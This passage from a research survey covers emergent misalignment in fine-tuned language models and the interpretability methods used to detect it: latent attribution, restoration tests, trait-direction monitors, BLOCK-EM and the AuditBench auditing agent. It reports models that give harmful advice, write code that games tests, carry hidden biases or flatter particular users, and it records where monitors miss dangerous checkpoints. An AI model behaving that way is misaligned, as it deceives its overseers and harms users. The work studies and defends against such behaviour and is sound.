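The length of a model's training answers may also make it appear to have acquired a lasting disposition. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After the first round, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions. As few as 40 examples of safe advice realigned it, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again, so the model seemed to have become good and resistant to corruption.

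The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to a similar length while keeping their meaning, they could make the realigned model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Length therefore explained much of the quick recovery and the later resistance, but not the original misalignment, which appeared before the model had seen any of the long answers.

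Rao and colleagues do not establish why length had this effect, and they used only one base model. Their result is mainly a reason to compare training sets of similar length before attributing a change to disposition. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar check and found, by contrast, that length explained little of the increase in errors. Their warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, but controlling for length reduced the increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

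The format of the training data can matter as much as its length. Li and colleagues found that misalignment fell both when they recast advice as code and when they recast insecure code as advice, by an average of 52.5% across their datasets. Neither format is therefore simply more dangerous than the other. Format influences how far a bad disposition spreads, even when the data is bad for other reasons.

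### Misalignment from taste

The most surprising cases involve training data with no harmful content. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes in music, art and atmosphere. To test whether training on unpopular tastes would make a model misaligned, he fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open questions about taste, each with an unpopular answer. Li and colleagues give an example from this dataset in which the assistant says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions 15.9% of the time.

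Woodruff checked whether the misalignment came from the preferences being unpopular or from expressing preferences at all. A model trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, was notably less misaligned. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the training answers stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

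One reader of the post asked whether the model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things. An AI judge might well mark down an unpopular opinion, as it marked down swearing. But another commenter pointed out that the standard questions include requests for advice, where a bad answer can do objective harm.

Li and colleagues' results are further evidence that the misalignment is real. In a Qwen model, the misalignment direction from the aesthetic data had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from bad medical advice. When they rewrote the aesthetic data as code, the similarity fell to −0.12. Training on taste can therefore change a model in much the same way as training on bad medical advice, if both use a conversational format.

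*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that scatological but harmless training data had the same kind of effect. It suggests that the data might break a human norm against bringing up such things at random, but calls this explanation very vague. A common explanation may be that people associate certain tastes and manners with a certain kind of character, and the model generalises from one to the other. The profanity study also fits this, since its model came to resemble someone who swears a lot, and it was only occasionally malicious.

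An auditor who compared GPT-4.1 before and after Woodruff's training might find that many of the largest changes concerned music and decoration, and stop looking. Nobody has published a ranking of this model's changes by size, so it is unknown whether the changes that cause the misalignment would appear near the top.

### Telling tone from disposition

To find out whether a fine-tuning change affected a model's tone or its disposition, researchers have to intervene on the change, for example by undoing it, and check whether the model's decisions change. The size and label of the change aren't enough to tell. If the model drops its exclamation marks but still refuses the same requests, corrects the same mistakes and gives the same advice, the change was one of tone. If those decisions change, it was at least partly one of disposition, even if it looked like a greeting or a set phrase.

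Restoring a latent to its original level is a better test than strong steering, as with the assistant-persona latent. An auditor can keep tone from influencing the judge's score by first having the answers rewritten in a neutral style and to a similar length.

Woodruff's experiment, which changed the training data, shows that data about taste can produce misalignment. It does not show that the model's new tastes cause its harmful advice, because training may have produced the two separately. One way to test this would be to remove the changes related to taste from the model. If the harmful advice remained, the tastes would be only another effect of the training.

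A researcher can also test whether changed words matter by swapping them between models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses this method to test whether a few changed tokens account for the gains from reinforcement learning. The base model writes an answer but takes a small number of tokens from the trained model, or the reverse. The experiment concerns reasoning, but an auditor could use the same design for tone. For example, the original medical model could write an answer, taking only the greeting and punctuation from the fine-tuned version. If the advice stays sound, those changes are harmless on that question. If a cheerful "Great idea!" leads the original model to approve of stopping antibiotics early, the greeting contributes to the bad advice.

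## Measuring effect in place of size

A latent can become more active during fine-tuning without contributing to the model's new behaviour, even if steering with that latent produces the same behaviour. An auditor ranking latents by effect instead of size therefore has to specify which effect to measure.

### Three questions about one latent

Suppose the medical model gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions, and an auditor suspects that a latent for reckless advice is responsible. The auditor can ask three things about the latent, each of which needs its own method.

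| Question | Method | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the latent change? | Activation difference: compare its average activation before and after fine-tuning | It rose from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Can the latent cause the behaviour? | Steering: add its direction to the original model at a chosen strength | At strength 10, a third of answers become harmful |
| Did its change cause the behaviour? | Restoration: return the latent to its earlier value in the fine-tuned model | Harmful answers fall from 20% to 18% |

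These results are compatible. Fine-tuning changed the latent, which can cause harm, but this change accounts for only a tenth of the harmful answers. Steering at strength 10 added over thirty times as much of the latent as fine-tuning did.

To restore a latent, the auditor runs the original model on the text that the fine-tuned model is reading or writing and records the latent's activation at each token. The auditor then adds (z_original − z_tuned)**d** to the fine-tuned model's activations, where **d** is the latent's direction, and runs the remaining layers. Ablation is a cruder test because it sets the latent to zero. In the example, it would also remove the 0.2 that was there before fine-tuning, which might make the model safer than the original was.

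A latent may still matter even if restoring it has no effect. Two latents might each be enough to cause the behaviour, so restoring either one alone changes nothing. The auditor therefore has to restore latents in groups as well as one at a time.

### From ablation to attribution

Ablating or restoring each of two million latents in turn would take too long. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a faster method that they developed at OpenAI. It estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer, and it needs only the misaligned model. The derivation has five steps:

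1. **Define the effect of removing a latent.** Take a prompt and an answer C that the model wrote. Let L be the answer's log-loss, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. Let **a**ₜ be the middle-layer activation at token t of the prompt, and **d**ᵢ the direction of latent i. The dot product **a**ₜ·**d**ᵢ then measures how much of that direction is present. *Mean ablation* replaces this amount with **ā**·**d**ᵢ, its average over a large set of prompts. If L rises as a result, the latent was making the answer more likely.
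2. **Replace the experiment with a slope.** Let **g**ₜ be the gradient of L with respect to **a**ₜ. For a small change along **d**ᵢ, L changes by **g**ₜ·**d**ᵢ per unit.
3. **Multiply the slope by the distance.** Mean ablation moves the activation by (**ā** − **a**ₜ)·**d**ᵢ, so the change in L is approximately δᵢ,ₜ = −(**g**ₜ·**d**ᵢ) × ((**a**ₜ − **ā**)·**d**ᵢ). This is the latent's *attribution* at token t. One backward pass through the model gives **g**ₜ at every token, and simple multiplication then gives the score of every latent.
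4. **Average over the tokens of the prompt.**
5. **Compare a bad answer with a good one.** Calculate the same score for an answer C′ to the same prompt that lacks the behaviour, subtract it from the score for C, and average the difference over many such pairs.

The last step removes latents that help the model write any answer at all. Consider three latents in the medical model, with made-up numbers:

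| Latent | Activation above average | Slope of L, harmful answer | Slope of L, sound answer | Attribution, harmful | Attribution, sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reckless advice | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Villains | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Medical vocabulary is the most active latent but makes both answers equally likely. The villain latent has the steepest slopes, so steering with it would probably work well, but it was no more active than usual and did not contribute to this answer. Only the latent for reckless advice was active and also favoured the harmful answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that a gradient alone finds the latents that could best cause an answer, while attribution finds the ones that did cause it. They therefore recommend using answers that the model itself produced.

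Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are the same for both and only the slopes differ. A latent that becomes active only after the answer begins therefore scores zero.

Attribution also compares the latent with its average over many prompts, not with its value before fine-tuning, so a latent could score highly because it has always favoured bad answers. An auditor with both models could replace the average, **ā**, with the original model's activation at the same token. The score would then be the latent's sensitivity multiplied by its change, which estimates the effect of restoring the latent to its original value.

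### Attribution against activation difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from it and ranked the latents by their difference in attribution. Many of the top-ranked latents were obviously connected with misalignment. The tokens closest in direction to the second-ranked latent included "murdering", and those closest to the fourth-ranked included "fraudulent".

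The other model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, the researchers collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers.

In both cases, researchers took the 100 latents with the highest attribution difference and the 100 with the highest activation difference between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then steered the misaligned model away from each latent and the aligned model towards it. The latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect, and more of them could change the behaviour in either direction.

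Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot these results without stating the counts, so it is hard to say how much better attribution did. The comparison also favoured attribution, because only that method used answers already sorted into good and bad. Steering was the test in both cases, and it shows whether a latent can cause a behaviour, whereas attribution is supposed to find latents that did cause it. So a latent that the model never used in its bad answers could still pass this test.

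The researchers expect activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both models and had the strongest steering effect on either list. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, since the aligned model had no misaligned behaviour to begin with. The researchers call this latent "provocative". It responds most strongly to long political arguments, and its associated tokens include "outrage", "revolt" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers.

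It is surprising that one latent controls both broad malice and excessive agreement with users. Perhaps both models had learned to give dramatic answers, which might encourage a user's mistaken belief as easily as a violent plan. But part of the latent's effect could also be a change in tone. GPT-5 graded the misalignment test and, like the judge in the profanity study, may have marked some answers down for their language.

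### How accurate the estimate is

Attribution assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole distance the latent moves. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested how well this holds in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, on tasks such as naming a country's language or doing simple sums.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked latents with a statistical score based on how their activations varied with the model's output across prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked latent, which raised the probability to 0.403. A gradient calculation predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked the example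 afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it.

Across the four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the score of the right answer in 91–97% of cases where ablation had any effect. A prediction based on correlation was right in 17–35% of cases. Because it used only the last token of the prompt and many latents were active earlier, it often predicted no change, which counted as an error.

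Attribution was also better at choosing latents. In 28 groups of candidates, it picked the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the statistical score. Sets of latents chosen by attribution also usually had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by the difference in average activation between two classes of prompt. That difference is the closest equivalent here to the activation difference between models.

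The estimate became unreliable when the researchers steered hard. When they based the steering strength on each latent's highest observed activation, attribution almost always predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that strength, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Attribution is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of moving a latent within its normal range. The tests used single models answering factual and linguistic questions, so the accuracy could be different for dispositions after fine-tuning.

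### Size along a known direction

An auditor who can describe a trait can measure how far fine-tuning moved the model along the direction for that trait, ignoring movement in other directions. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* for this in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can derive such a vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations with and without the trait. Developers can use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it from the activations to suppress the trait.

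This approach can detect traits that the training data does not visibly contain. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on data the teacher produced, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher's vector for the trait during training. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the same vectors.

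Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared the size of a change along chosen directions with its overall size. They used four models with 7–9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each trait's direction, they gave the original model five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, paired each prompt with 30 questions, and took the difference in average activation between the two sets.

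They then fine-tuned the models on various datasets. Every ten training steps, they ran each model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. Using four of the datasets, they fitted a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) from three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They fitted similar formulas to other measures for comparison:

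| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Adapter norm, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Adapter norm, total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

AUROC is the probability that a dangerous checkpoint receives a higher score than a safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The size of a change along the right directions predicted misalignment very well, but seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

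The length of the activation change, a plain measure of size, distinguished dangerous checkpoints from safe ones slightly better by AUROC than the single persona vector did. One reason is that much of the harmless training in this experiment, on number sequences and school maths, changed the models' activations only a little.

A stricter test removed that advantage. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports, and separate copies on harmless answers to the same questions. After reckless training, 7.4–26.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.46% after harmless training. Yet harmless training moved the activations within the seven trait directions 72% as far as reckless training did in the Llama model, and 65% as far in the Qwen model. The combination of movements along the seven directions distinguished the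 two kinds of training much better than the overall size of the movement did. With the formulas unchanged, the seven-number monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

Part of any such movement may be a side effect of fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, each trained towards a different trait. A single direction shared by all 24 accounted for about half the length of each activation shift. No two shifts pointed in opposite directions, even for traits that tend to be behavioural opposites. If a persona vector overlaps with this shared direction, harmless training will appear to strengthen the trait, which might explain some of the false alarms from the evil vector. Comparing with a harmless fine-tune, as Vetter and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

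The monitor needs careful calibration. When the researchers removed the bad-advice and extreme-sports datasets from the calibration data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Formulas fitted to models trained with adapters missed over 21% when the researchers trained all the weights instead. The monitor also didn't usually give early warning. Across 24 dangerous training runs, it flagged the danger before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its advantage is that reading activations takes fewer resources than generating and grading answers.

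### Holding causal latents still

Another way to test whether a change caused a behaviour is to train the model again while preventing that change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and wrong financial advice. They began, like Wang and colleagues, with a shortlist based on size, then ranked the latents by effect:

1. They measured activation differences on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, and kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
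2. They steered the original model with each latent to see whether it caused misalignment, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction to see whether that repaired it. About 80 latents went on to the next stage.
3. They tried a range of strengths for each of these, with the same 10% limit on incoherent answers, and kept the best 20.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a latent that had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty at each token is the square of any rise above its activation in the original model, multiplied by a strength λ. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.09λ, and a fall gives none. For latents that had fallen, the penalty applies only to falls.

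Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general test questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the one with the penalty brought misalignment down to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models' tendency to give the bad advice they were trained on fell by only about 4%. The resulting models misbehaved mainly on the subject of their training, which rarely happens with ordinary fine-tuning.

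Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared ways of choosing the 20 latents to block. Blocking 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Blocking the 20 with the largest activation differences reduced it somewhat, but much less than blocking the 20 chosen by steering. At least in this model, the largest changes included some that mattered, but testing the effects of a larger shortlist found a considerably better set.

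No small group of latents within the set seemed to be responsible for the misalignment. It fell sharply once the researchers had blocked about 13 latents. Blocking only the three added just before that drop had little effect, so an auditor who tested latents one at a time could have dismissed all three.

### How misalignment returned

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes through the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned. The penalty had stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked latents had not moved in the harmful direction and the model was producing the behaviour in another way.

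To find out where the misalignment arose, the researchers ran the original and misaligned models on the same text. At each new token of the answer, they replaced the misaligned model's activation with the original model's at layer 20, where they had applied the penalty. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The misaligned model's upper layers were still in place, so they could not produce the misalignment by themselves.

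This is a restoration test of a whole layer instead of a single latent. It shows that changes at or below layer 20 were necessary for the misalignment, but doesn't identify which ones. A new search at that layer found 20 other latents that could steer the behaviour, though on average only about 60% as well as the original set. Blocking both these and the original latents kept misalignment lower during long training.

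In the shorter training run, preventing the 20 latents from changing largely prevented the misalignment, so their changes probably caused most of it. But in the longer run, the same behaviour developed without those changes. An auditor who certified a model as safe because known latents had not changed could therefore be wrong, especially if training had prevented them from changing.

### What effect measures need

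The main objection to measuring effect is that an auditor first has to name a behaviour. If nobody has thought to look for a secret political loyalty, nobody will rank changes by their effect on it. Attribution needs examples of good and bad answers. A persona vector needs a description of the trait, and BLOCK-EM needs a model that already misbehaves, prompts that reveal the misbehaviour and a judge to grade the answers. Activation difference and the Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues need only two models and some text.

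An auditor can measure effect without first choosing a behaviour to test by measuring KL divergence from the original model. But changes in layout and phrasing can dominate the divergence. Testing a standard list of traits, as Nghiem and colleagues did, avoids that problem but covers only the traits on the list.

A common reply is to shortlist changes by size and then rank them by effect. BLOCK-EM is good evidence that this can work. Its shortlist of 500 latents was about 0.4% of the dictionary, yet it contained enough causal latents to prevent most of the misalignment in ordinary training. The 20 largest changes were not enough to do this.

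Steering can't recover a latent that the shortlist left out, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing give as a reason for developing attribution. The auditor may find 20 others that steer the model convincingly, but those results won't show that one is missing. The auditor can check by restoring all the shortlisted latents together. If much of the misbehaviour remains, some of its causes lie outside the shortlist.

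When an auditor has identified the behaviour to investigate, attribution can make a shortlist based on size unnecessary. Scoring 35 pairs of answers takes only 70 backward passes, which cover every latent in the dictionary, and steering can then test the best candidates. Attribution and the restoration check both require knowing which answers count as bad, so an auditor who hasn't identified a behaviour can use neither. Size is most useful in this case, but the important latents it misses are also hardest to detect.

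### Whether internal tools help investigators

*AuditBench* tested how well an AI agent could discover a model's hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models trained on synthetic documents and then given the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points in models given the stronger training.

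Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall but helped greatly in one case. Some models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found by conversation in only one of 16 runs. With an SAE it found the bias in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Other tools did better on the same models, finding the bias in up to 15 runs.

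This is weak evidence against the methods for comparing models. The SAE tool listed the top 50 latents at each token as the suspect model processed generic prompts. It did not compare this model with the original or estimate any latent's effect on behaviour, so *AuditBench* does not show whether activation difference or attribution would have helped more.

The benchmark shows that relevant evidence may not lead to the right conclusion. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The SAE surfaced latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Producing the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. Ranking the latents better would not by itself solve this, since someone still has to work out what a latent implies about the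 model's behaviour.

Measuring a change's effect requires a hypothesis about which behaviour to test, and conversation with the model can sometimes supply one. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but when another tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated staff from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Attribution requires paired answers from a test like this, one flattering and one balanced.
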